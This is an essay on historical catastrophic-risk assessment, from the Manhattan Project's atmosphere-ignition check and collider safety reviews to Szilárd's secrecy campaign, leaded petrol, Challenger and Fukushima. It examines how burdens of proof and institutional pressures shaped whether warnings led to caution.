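Bethe (1946) explained the reasoning to the public that March, when the US Navy was planning to explode atomic bombs at sea. A bomb would heat the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees. The centre of an ordinary star is about twenty times hotter, yet the carbon in the Sun would take several million years to burn, at least 10¹⁴ times slower than an explosion. Stars keep burning because their heat escapes so slowly, whereas a small volume of hot water would cool almost at once. Bethe treated the stars only as supporting evidence, since astronomers' figures for their temperatures also depended on theory. He added that a new, detailed check would be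 "absolutely essential" before anyone tested an improved bomb.

Later work supported him. In 1979, two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would require a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons and water with about twenty times more deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, than seawater has.

The physicists took the danger seriously enough to calculate it, and they deliberately chose assumptions that would overstate it. But the check was only a small burden on the project, and because it produced the result everyone wanted, nobody learned whether the project would have stopped if the result had been different.

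### The story of three in a million

Compton is supposed to have decided in advance to halt the work if the chance of destroying the world was more than about three in a million. The novelist Pearl Buck reported this in 1959, adding that the calculated chance was slightly less. Roughly 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone equals about 7,000 expected deaths.

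Kent thinks Compton probably did say this, because he never corrected an account that made him look reckless. Yet Kent cannot see how any meaningful calculation could have produced the figure, and the 1946 report contains no probability. Bethe dismissed the story. In the 1970s, he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, but in 2000 he suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". Nautilus reports that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and that it is unclear how much of the interview took place.

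Compton may have had such a limit in mind, but the story is poor evidence that the project ever applied one. Bethe wrote that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

### Cosmic rays as earlier experiments

The next well-known scare came in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together. Replying to a magazine letter about black holes, the physicist Frank Wilczek mentioned another possible disaster and called it "not plausible". Reporters began calling anyway. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), Brookhaven's director then chose four physicists, including Wilczek, to examine the danger. They finished by the end of September and saw no reason to delay the collider. A delay might have benefited a rival laboratory, CERN,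 near Geneva.

Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three disasters in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. A collision might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. It might shift empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Or it might produce a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter containing particles called strange quarks, which could convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

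The third disaster requires several unlikely things to be true together. Strange matter must be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it must last long enough to be dangerous, and a collider must be able to make one. The lump must also have a negative charge, because a positive one would repel the nuclei around it. The panel thought theory alone was enough to rule this out.

The panel also had evidence from cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space that include some heavy nuclei. Iron nuclei at the energies of an older Brookhaven machine have struck iron on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times over the Moon's life without destroying it. The evidence on whether collisions could make empty space collapse comes from the whole visible past of the universe. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had estimated in 1983, when RHIC was only a proposal, that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had already occurred.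 RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹ over ten years.

A cosmic ray hitting the Moon differs from a collider beam because it strikes a nucleus at rest. Whatever it produces flies on at high speed and may break up before it can do harm. A collider makes two beams meet head-on, which can leave the product almost stationary. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Dangerous strangelets from those collisions would eventually drift into newly forming stars and make them explode. The three physicists used the number of exploding stars that astronomers see to calculate that the chance of disaster at RHIC was below 2 in a billion per year. This argument also has a gap, because a strangelet might last long enough to do damage on Earth but decay before it reached a star.

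CERN faced the same questions about its more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). A panel found no danger in 2003, and CERN asked for an update as the machine neared completion. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) estimated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's energy had hit the Earth. Each of the LHC's two main detectors would record about 10¹⁷ collisions, so cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of the LHC's programme on Earth about 100,000 times. For the Sun, which has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, the figure is about a billion.

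Black holes needed more attention for the LHC than they had for Brookhaven's collider, because theorists had since proposed extra dimensions of space in which gravity could become strong enough for the LHC to make tiny ones. Physicists expect these to evaporate immediately, but nobody has observed this, so Ellis and colleagues considered what would happen if they survived. Any electrically charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun long ago, and both still exist. Neutral ones might pass straight through, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop them. If such black holes grew fast enough to threaten the Earth, they would have consumed those stars too, but astronomers can see very old stars of both kinds.

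### Kent's criticism of the collider bounds

Kent objected that RHIC's defenders had presented the bounds from cosmic rays as sufficient on their own, though he did not claim that RHIC was dangerous. Dar and his colleagues' limit on the chance of a catastrophe comes to 2 in 100 million over ten years. Multiplying that by the world's population of 6 billion gives an expected toll of up to 120 deaths. Kent thought no government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. Regulators routinely multiply the chance of a harm by its size, though De Rújula called doing so here "absurd".

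The first version of the Brookhaven panel's report was harder to defend. Under its most cautious assumptions, the Moon's survival showed only that the risk was below about 1 in 10,000, which the panel said left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent complained, the panel removed the phrase, recalculated the limit as 1 in 100,000 and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. Even at the new limit, the expected number of deaths would be 60,000. Kent understood that officials had approved the collider partly on the basis of the first version, and Brookhaven's website still linked to that version in April 2003.

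These limits are also less strict than they appear. The panel assumed, in effect, that the Moon's long exposure would have produced one dangerous strangelet on average, which would still leave the Moon a 37 per cent chance of surviving. Applying the 95 per cent standard behind the 3/*n* rule would make each limit about three times higher.

Kent acknowledged that the limits were upper limits, not estimates, and that the true risk could well be zero. In its revised version, the panel stressed that it found the theoretical arguments compelling enough without the limits. Kent allowed that this position might be defensible, but the panel had first made a different case, which was the one the public had heard.

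Kent also argued that particle physicists can say whether a strangelet is likely to exist but have no special knowledge of how much risk the public should bear. He compared the limits with British rules for nuclear waste, which aim to keep the risk to the few people most exposed below one in a million per year. He argued that applying such a policy consistently to the whole population would require the risk of global catastrophe to be far below 1 in 10¹⁵ per year. He wanted society to agree on acceptable risk limits before anyone proposed an experiment, and he wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to help assess its risks.

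Some people at the laboratories preferred to compare the colliders with asteroids. They suggested that if there is already a natural extinction risk of about one in a billion per year, a smaller artificial risk is tolerable. Kent replied that a natural danger does not entitle anyone to impose an avoidable one. His own standard may be impossible to meet, but he was surely right that the people running an experiment should not choose the standard after seeing the result. CERN did not follow his advice on independence in 2008, when four of the five people who wrote its safety review worked in its own theory division.

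### When the safety argument may be wrong

Michelangelo Mangano, one of those four, once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No human being is that reliable. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then:

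P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that this is one in a billion, that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and that a wrong argument would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is wrong adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the reported risk, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so lowering the report's own figure would barely change it.

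A 1 in 1,000 chance of error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they checked all of them as closely as the top journals do. The argument about exploding stars has around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent.

The RHIC argument had a flaw. In 2005, five years after the collider began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that even if planets were often destroyed, any observers would be living on one that had survived. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this using estimates of when planets formed, and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year.

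The formula's weak point is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, because nobody knows how to estimate it. If it were only one in a billion, the total would stay at about one in a billion. Most flawed proofs that something is safe concern things that are safe anyway. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed a limit of 1,000 expected deaths and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw. P(X|not A) would then have to be below 0.15 per cent, which they thought "overly bold" to assume without a further argument. A physicist who considers the disasters pure invention would find 0.15 per cent absurdly high. As with long records of safe operation, the result depends largely on people's initial beliefs.

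Ord and colleagues argue that the formula does not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Without any plausible mechanism, they say, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also accept that their own reasoning may be wrong. But even if there were a 90 per cent chance that the report's figure should be taken at face value, the risk in the example would still be about one in 10 million.

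A second, independent argument usually improves a risk assessment more than greater precision in the first. The work on black holes at the LHC comes close to providing such arguments, because each step assumes that the previous one has failed. But the steps are not fully independent, since they all use some of the same physics. Ord and colleagues also recommend having one team assess the risk and another argue that the danger is real. Kent had proposed much the same in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. Outside criticism can serve a similar purpose, as it did when the evaluation group METR reviewed the AI company Anthropic's risk report in 2026.

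### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers worked at Los Alamos, as had the physicists who ruled out igniting the air. The bomb produced 15 megatons. The designers had expected 6 to 7, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, though other accounts put the forecast a little lower or higher.

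The designers misjudged how the fuel would behave. About 40 per cent of its lithium was the isotope lithium-6, which they knew would feed the fusion reaction, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. They expected the rest, lithium-7, to contribute very little, but fast neutrons split it as well, which supplied much more fuel. Ord and colleagues call the error a failure of the model, because the designers understood the underlying physics but left out a process that mattered.

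Fallout from the Castle Bravo test spread over 7,000 square miles and reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Rongelap Atoll became uninhabitable, according to the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70*. The public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which followed an accident, as such rules usually do.

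Castle Bravo shows that able physicists can overlook an important reaction even when they know that lives are at stake. It casts less doubt on the earlier work on the atmosphere. The designers' best guess at the yield was wrong by a factor of about two and a half. An error of that size would not have changed Bethe's conclusion, because he had found that ignition failed by many powers of ten at the temperatures a bomb could produce. A margin is convincing when it is much larger than the mistakes people are known to make. For hazards that nobody can model this well, it is hard to say how large those mistakes might be.

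### Szilárd's secrecy campaign

If the atomic bomb had ignited the atmosphere, it would have killed its builders along with everyone else, so no government could gain by ignoring the danger. The Hungarian physicist Leó Szilárd worried instead about a bomb that worked as intended. In 1934, more than four years before anyone discovered fission, he applied for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction and noted that it could cause explosions. The British War Office declined to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to in 1936, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*.

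Physics Today (1976) recounts that leading British physicists thought Szilárd's chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he was then considering. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for money, and they found secrecy alien to science. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), it is unclear whether Szilárd meant the patent to hide the idea or to interest the military, and it did neither. *New report* summarises a case study by Katja Grace for MIRI, an institute concerned with AI risk.

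Szilárd had more success after the discovery of fission. In the spring of 1939, he and several other physicists who had emigrated to the United States asked colleagues to stop publishing results that could help Germany build a bomb. Enrico Fermi disagreed but went along with the majority. Leading American and British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused, apparently because one relevant letter had already appeared in an American journal, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. He then published his measurements of the neutrons that fission releases. MIRI credits this paper with prompting several countries to begin weapons programmes.

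The halt to genetic engineering in 1974 also depended on voluntary agreement, but most of the laboratories involved relied on a few public funders, and a scientist who waited lost only some time. In 1939, a single refusal could make everyone else's silence much less useful, and physicists in Britain and America had no leverage over a colleague in France. They also could not check what German physicists were doing or expect them to join.

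The norm of withholding results did take hold in the United States in 1940. Fermi's group withheld a measurement showing that graphite could be used in a reactor, while German physicists abandoned graphite because of a mistaken measurement. In May, a Princeton physicist asked Szilárd whether to hold back a paper on atomic energy from uranium. MIRI judges that the secrecy campaign probably slowed the German project on average, but this may have mattered little because the Germans were far behind for other reasons.

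By then Szilárd was also urging the American government to act. He drafted a letter, signed by Albert Einstein, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build atomic bombs. Roosevelt received it in October 1939. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Leo Szilard* treats the letter as the start of a path to the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, but MIRI finds little sign that the committee Roosevelt set up caused the programme to accelerate later. Szilárd later helped build the first nuclear reactor.

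This followed fairly naturally from the danger Szilárd had identified. Keeping results from Germany and building the bomb first could both prevent a German monopoly, but only building it first would work if secrecy failed. He had foreseen that the weapon was possible, but he had no way to stop a rival from building it. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the American work continued. In June, Szilárd helped write a report urging the government to demonstrate the bomb without using it in combat. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

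## Leaded petrol, Challenger and Fukushima, where warnings did not produce caution

Szilárd had no authority over the governments he feared. With leaded petrol, the space shuttle Challenger and the Fukushima nuclear plant, however, people who had heard a warning could have stopped, or at least waited, and did not. These hazards were not complete surprises, but none had yet caused the kind of harm that followed. Lead had poisoned workers for centuries, but never a whole population through car exhaust. No shuttle had been lost to a damaged seal, and no tsunami had caused a reactor to melt down.

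### Lead in petrol

Engines of the early 1920s "knocked" when fuel burned too abruptly, which wasted power. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a General Motors chemist, found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol prevented knocking. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* dates the first warning about exhaust to 1922, before sales began, when the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger on busy roads. The service's head, the Surgeon General, asked General Motors about this. Midgley replied that the company had considered it seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", and that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect.

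General Motors did look for data, but it wanted control over the research. In March 1922 it approached the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson, who wanted to investigate without the company dictating to him. He later said that the company had dropped the matter. General Motors then paid the government's Bureau of Mines to test exhaust on animals. The bureau agreed to send drafts to the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, for "comments, criticism and approval". Bureau staff wrote "ethyl" instead of "lead" even in internal letters.

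In October 1924, five men who worked with tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died within days of one another, after hallucinations and violent delirium. Another 35 had severe symptoms, and at least six workers had already died at two other plants. The deaths proved that the concentrated liquid could kill but provided little evidence about the traces in exhaust, and the companies exploited that difference. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines published its finding that exhaust posed no danger to the public. Critics, including the dean of Harvard Medical School, objected that the Bureau had tested too few animals for too short a time.

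The Surgeon General called a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925, two weeks after Ethyl had suspended sales. According to the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), he opened by explaining that no federal law would let him restrict the additive even if it proved harmful, though states and cities could ban it and the companies could withdraw it. Henderson remarked that the government would already have the power it needed if petrol were a food.

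Henderson also calculated how much lead people would breathe in traffic. The air in New York's streets contained about one part of carbon monoxide in 10,000, and a car burning leaded petrol would emit about 1.4 milligrams of lead with each litre of carbon monoxide. He estimated that a person who spent ten hours in heavy traffic would breathe 4,000 to 5,000 litres of air, containing about half a milligram of lead. He cited an estimate that 1 milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. His figures were rough, and he conceded that some lead would stay in the muffler, but the dose he calculated was only about a factor of two below that level, and the exposure would last a lifetime.

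Alice Hamilton of Harvard, an expert on industrial poisons, doubted that anyone could make the additive safe in general use, because nobody could supervise every garage in the country the way an owner supervises a factory. She asked the chemists to find something else. In 1916, she said, a solvent in the varnish on fighter planes was making British aircraft workers ill. Twelve died, about as many as the American additive had already killed in peacetime. Members of Parliament asked about each death, and by 1917 the government's chemists had found a substitute, despite the war.

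### Kehoe's rule

Robert Kehoe, a young doctor whom General Motors had hired to study the hazards at its plants, promised on the companies' behalf that if anyone could show an actual danger to the public, distribution of leaded petrol "will be discontinued from that moment". Until then, he said, nobody should discard such a useful material "on the basis of opinions". Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and said the decision must be based on facts, not fears. M. DeM. Touart, a New York hospital doctor, proposed instead that the companies keep the petrol off the market until somebody had conclusively shown it was not poisonous.

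Kehoe's position won, and *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) describes how it governed the argument over lead for about four decades. Alan Loeb, whose research Nriagu draws on, named it the Kehoe rule. The burden of proof was at first much the same for CFCs, which DuPont also promised to give up if reputable evidence showed harm. But American and Swedish regulators banned most CFC spray cans without waiting for anyone to observe the harm.

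The end of the conference shows how careful Ethyl was to keep control of the decision to stop sales. The first draft of the closing resolution called for sales to stop until a committee of experts had reported. Howard said his side was inclined to agree with stopping but would "object most strenuously to this conference taking such action". The delegates then dropped the demand and praised the company's voluntary pause as wise. Ethyl did pause sales and lost money by doing so, but no outsider had any say over when the pause ended.

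The committee had seven months and examined 252 men, including drivers, garage hands and factory workers. Its report, *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926), found "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol if it was properly regulated. The committee acknowledged that it had studied few people for a short time and that longer experience might reveal chronic disease, so it said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". The investigation nevertheless lapsed. Kehoe advised the Public Health Service that industry should pay for further studies, the service agreed, and the companies funded virtually all the research for the next forty years.

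Kehoe's rule works fairly well when harm appears quickly, when somebody independent is looking for it, and when stopping the activity also stops the harm. Lead met none of these conditions. It accumulates in the body and causes damage without obvious symptoms. According to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, Henderson predicted in April 1925 that the poisoning would develop so insidiously that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government recognised the danger. Lead that has settled in soil also stays there after leaded petrol is no longer sold.

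The people with the data could also misread them. Kehoe found lead in workers who did not handle the additive and concluded that some lead was normal. When critics said that these workers had been exposed as well, he tested farmers in a remote part of Mexico, found lead in them and in their food and utensils, and took this as proof that the lead was natural. But both of his comparison groups were contaminated. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that Americans carried up to 100 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors, according to Caltech.

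Alternatives also existed. In 1921 Midgley drove a car to an engineers' meeting on petrol mixed with 30 per cent alcohol, and praised the fuel. By 1925 he and his superior, Charles Kettering, were telling the newspapers that no other material would work. Alcohol was more expensive, and Midgley had estimated that making it from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon. The companies therefore had an honest commercial reason to prefer lead, but no honest reason to deny that there was a choice. The conference had been expected to spend days on alternatives but closed after one day.

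The rule finally ended when an agency had both the power to act and a lower standard of proof. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, recall drafting the first American limits on lead in petrol to be set on health grounds. The Environmental Protection Agency, where they worked on the draft, issued the limits in 1973. It read the Clean Air Act of 1970 as allowing it to act without irrefutable evidence of harm. Opponents forecast that as many as 50 refineries might close, but only one did. There was also an engineering reason to remove lead, which ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet other pollution limits. Between the late 1970s and about 2000, the share of young American children with high levels of lead in their blood fell by 98 per cent.

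### The shuttle's seals

Engineers found the fault in the space shuttle's boosters in less than forty years. Each solid-fuel booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint against burning gas, the second as a backup for the first. In 1977 the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, filled a booster case with water under pressure and found that the joints opened slightly when they should have closed, which meant the second ring could lose contact just when it was needed.

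Thiokol thought this unimportant, but engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, disagreed. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) reproduces their objections. Leon Ray wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design alone was unacceptable. In a January 1978 memo, Marshall engineers called a proper seal "mandatory to prevent hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure", and in another a year later they rejected Thiokol's position outright. The commission found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol apparently never received them.

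On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded one of the main O-rings to a depth of 0.053 inches (1.3 millimetres), about a fifth of its thickness. The design allowed for no erosion. Managers did not mention it at the top-level review before the next flight. At the end of 1982, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center accepted that the second ring was not a reliable backup and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. Flights continued, and more rings came back scorched.

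In July 1985, after a backup ring in another joint was damaged, NASA imposed a launch constraint, which was supposed to prevent flights until someone resolved the problem. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at Marshall, waived it for six flights in a row. The officials above him who approved launches knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers, according to the Rogers Commission.

### The evening before the launch

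On 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the Florida launch site would be about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. The rubber rings were stiff and slow to seal when cold, and gas had blown past them on the coldest earlier launch, at 53°F (12°C). The engineers described their worries in a first telephone conference at 5.45 p.m. Judson Lovingood, a Marshall manager on the call, understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay and thought senior officials should know. Stanley Reinartz, another Marshall manager also on the call, heard only questions that needed looking into and decided not to report them to his superiors.

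In a second conference that evening, Thiokol advised against launching below 53°F. Marshall's managers disputed the evidence, arguing that one earlier flight had leaked gas at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to explain the damage. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about 35. Its senior managers reversed the advice without seeking their engineers' agreement, and one of them told the head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat", according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing its crew of seven.

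The evidence was stronger than it looked that night, because the discussion concentrated on the flights with damage and left out those without. All three launches below 61°F had damaged O-rings, compared with four of the 21 warmer ones. If damage were unrelated to temperature, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all three of the coldest would be about 2 per cent (35/2,024). Choosing the 61-degree dividing line after seeing the data makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it was, but the evidence would still have justified waiting for a warmer afternoon.

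Launch reviews normally required a contractor to show that its equipment was ready. On the evening before the Challenger launch, the people asking for a delay had to show that it was not ready, though no rule had changed and nobody announced the change in practice. Robert Lund, the head of engineering at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster motors, later testified that the company had found itself trying to prove that the motor would not work, and could not.

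### Normalisation of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan tried to explain how careful people came to accept burnt seals. She concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, not broken them as she had expected. In her account, following the rules led them into error through what she called the *normalisation of deviance*.

Each time an inspection found damage that the design did not predict, the engineers formally acknowledged that the risk might be higher. They then investigated, found a cause and a reason to think the damage would stay within limits, and recorded the risk as acceptable. Once the shuttle had flown and returned, they treated that damage as normal and judged the next anomaly against it. When erosion reached a third of an O-ring's radius, managers spoke of a safety factor of three, because tests suggested that a ring would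 fail only if it was cut a full radius deep. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, objected in an appendix to its report that a seal designed not to erode has no safety factor once it erodes, because the erosion shows that nobody understood the joint.

The shuttle's 24 flights without a loss were weak evidence that it was safe. By the usual formula, that record is compatible with a loss rate of up to about 12 per cent. Feynman reported that working engineers put the risk near 1 in 100 and management near 1 in 100,000. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

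Some of the best support for Vaughan's theory comes from Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest against the launch. He told the commission that test results had given him a "comfort basis of continuing to fly under normal circumstances". He too had come to accept damaged seals, and he objected because the launch would be colder than the conditions he had accepted. Lucky escapes similarly reassured people in the near-miss experiments. The loss of Columbia in 2003, after Vaughan had published her theory, also supports it. A piece of insulating foam fatally damaged the shuttle after NASA had spent years treating foam strikes as a maintenance matter.

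Critics object that this account lets managers off lightly. NASA had promised Congress and its customers frequent, cheap flights. It flew nine in 1985 and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990, and a redesign of the joint would have grounded the fleet. Ray and his colleagues had not normalised the risk when their memos went unanswered. One person decided to waive a constraint six times without telling the officials responsible for the launch. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission concluded that managers there and at Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous.

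Vaughan thought that pressure to keep to the launch schedule had become so routine that people no longer noticed themselves yielding to it. That fits the years from 1981 to 1985 quite well, but the evening before the Challenger launch less well. By then the engineers were saying that the launch fell outside even the relaxed standard, so an organisation that merely judged each flight by the previous one would have had grounds to stop. The launch went ahead because managers wanted it and had the authority to overrule the engineers.

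### Fukushima's tsunami estimate

Some of the evidence that a tsunami could threaten the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant was more than a thousand years old. In 869 the Jogan earthquake sent a tsunami across the Sendai plain, north of where the plant was later built, and a court chronicle records about a thousand deaths. From the late 1980s, geologists digging in the plain found a layer of sand that the sea had carried kilometres inland, with older layers beneath it. In 2001 Koji Minoura and colleagues estimated that such tsunamis came every 800 to 1,100 years and warned that another was possible. If one comes every thousand years on average, a plant has about a 4 per cent chance of facing at least one in a 40-year life, which is very high for an event that could destroy several reactors.

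The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) designed the Fukushima Daiichi plant in the 1960s for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, based on waves that reached the coast from Chile in 1960. The main reactor buildings stood 10 metres above the sea, and most of the emergency generators were in basements. TEPCO raised the design tsunami height to 5.7 metres in 2002. The same year, a government earthquake panel said that a large tsunami earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-eastern coast, and put the chance at about 20 per cent in 30 years.

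In 2008 TEPCO's engineers applied a model of an 1896 earthquake farther north to the sea off Fukushima and calculated a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres at the site. Staff told the executive Sakae Muto that a sea wall might cost tens of billions of yen and take four years. In July he decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the method further. A separate estimate based on the Jogan tsunami was about 9 metres, which would have flooded the pumps by the shore but not the reactor buildings.

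The study was still going on in 2011. The company gave its regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March. Four days later, a magnitude 9 earthquake caused a tsunami that flooded the site, reaching about 15 metres in places. The water disabled the generators and electrical panels, and three reactors melted down.

TEPCO had plausible reasons to ask for more study. No earthquake of that kind was on record off Fukushima, seismologists disagreed about whether one could happen there, and the engineers' society was the accepted authority on tsunami heights. But TEPCO took no precautions while it waited. It could have made doors watertight or put spare batteries and generators on higher ground for far less than the price of a seawall. A request for more evidence is easier to defend when the people making it also take precautions in case the evidence confirms the danger.

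### A regulator that did not want to know

The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, could have insisted that TEPCO act. At one of the agency's review meetings in June 2009, the geologist Yukinobu Okamura asked why TEPCO's assessment left out the Jogan earthquake. The company's representative answered that the historical damage had not been great, and the agency let the plant keep operating. The agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it depended on the industry for much of its expertise.

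An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that the Fukushima accident "could and should have been foreseen and prevented". It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and found that the regulators had come to serve the industry they supervised. That October, TEPCO admitted it had feared that new safety measures might suggest the existing plants were unsafe, encourage lawsuits and lead to demands for a shutdown. The European Environment Agency cites how Japan played down nuclear risks as a case of misplaced reassurance. The industry had told the public that a severe accident could not happen, which made it hard to prepare for one openly.

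Japanese courts have been more sympathetic to the company's executives. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld their acquittals on criminal charges. The courts had found the 2002 forecast too uncertain to oblige them to shut the plant. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable for failing to order protection, because a wall built for the 2008 estimate would probably not have held back the actual tsunami, which was larger and came from a different direction. This reasoning is a fair basis for not imprisoning anyone, but it does not show that doing nothing was prudent, and the company could have taken measures other than building a wall.

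Two other plants make the decision harder to excuse. The Tohoku Electric Power Company's Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake and met a tsunami of about 13 metres. It survived because the company had built it 14.8 metres above the sea, at the insistence of a former vice-president, Yanosuke Hirai, who had the Jogan tsunami in mind. The company's engineers had published some of the first measurements of the sand that the Jogan tsunami deposited. At Tokai, south of Fukushima, the operator was raising the wall around its seawater pumps because the local government had revised its tsunami forecast. The work was almost complete when the tsunami came, and the wall protected enough pumps to cool the reactor.

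The same national regulator oversaw all three companies and let each be as careful as it chose, so weak regulation cannot be the whole explanation. Large tsunamis had also struck the coast around Onagawa in 1896 and 1933, within living memory when the company planned the plant, whereas people around Fukushima had no such memories. Hirai's caution may therefore have come as much from disasters other people had experienced as from imagination.

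### Late lessons from early warnings

The European Environment Agency has collected many more cases in which caution came late, in two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001 and 2013). It asked specialists to write the history of a hazard they knew well, gave contributors to the second volume the same seven questions, and had other experts review the drafts. Many contributors had been involved in the disputes they described. They knew the documents, but somebody who has spent years urging action may find the early warnings clearer than they looked to the people who received them.

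The agency chose its cases largely because caution had come late. It acknowledges that most are "false negatives", in which warnings existed but nobody took preventive action. It added a chapter on false alarms to the second volume to help correct the imbalance.

Asbestos is its longest example. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that the dust was injuring workers and that its particles looked jagged under the microscope. Britain regulated the dust in some factories from the early 1930s but did not ban the last common type of asbestos until 1999. Meanwhile, the known harms grew from lung scarring to include lung cancer, identified in 1955, and mesothelioma, identified around 1960. The agency calls this "harm expansion" and also sees it in lead, tobacco and radiation. If it is common, a regulator who waits for full proof of the first harm will usually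 underestimate the total.

The European Environment Agency drew twelve lessons from the first volume. It said governments should take account of what nobody knows, monitor health and the environment over the long term, look for blind spots, and get different disciplines to talk to one another. When regulators judge a technology, they should test it under real conditions, examine its claimed benefits as sceptically as its risks, compare it with alternatives, and consult workers and local people as well as specialists. The remaining lessons are to allow for different groups' values, keep regulators independent, remove institutional obstacles to learning, and act on "reasonable grounds for concern" without waiting for endless analysis.

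Most of these lessons are hard to disagree with, which is a weakness because people can accept them without becoming more cautious. The delegates in Washington in 1925 already had nearly all of them, from the need for monitoring to the case for alternatives. The lesson about real conditions is more useful, since Hamilton argued that a poison which can be controlled in a well-run factory may be impossible to control in every garage. Also more useful is the agency's argument that choosing a level of proof is a political decision, which depends on the size of the harm, the benefits and the consequences of being wrong either way. Kehoe, however, presented his level of proof as simple respect for facts, and TEPCO's managers left the choice to a committee of engineers.

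The agency also distinguishes risk, where people know both the possible harm and its probability, from uncertainty, where they know the harm but not the probability, and from ignorance, where they know neither. Lead, the O-rings and the tsunami were all cases of uncertainty by this definition, because somebody had identified the harm in advance and people argued about how likely it was.

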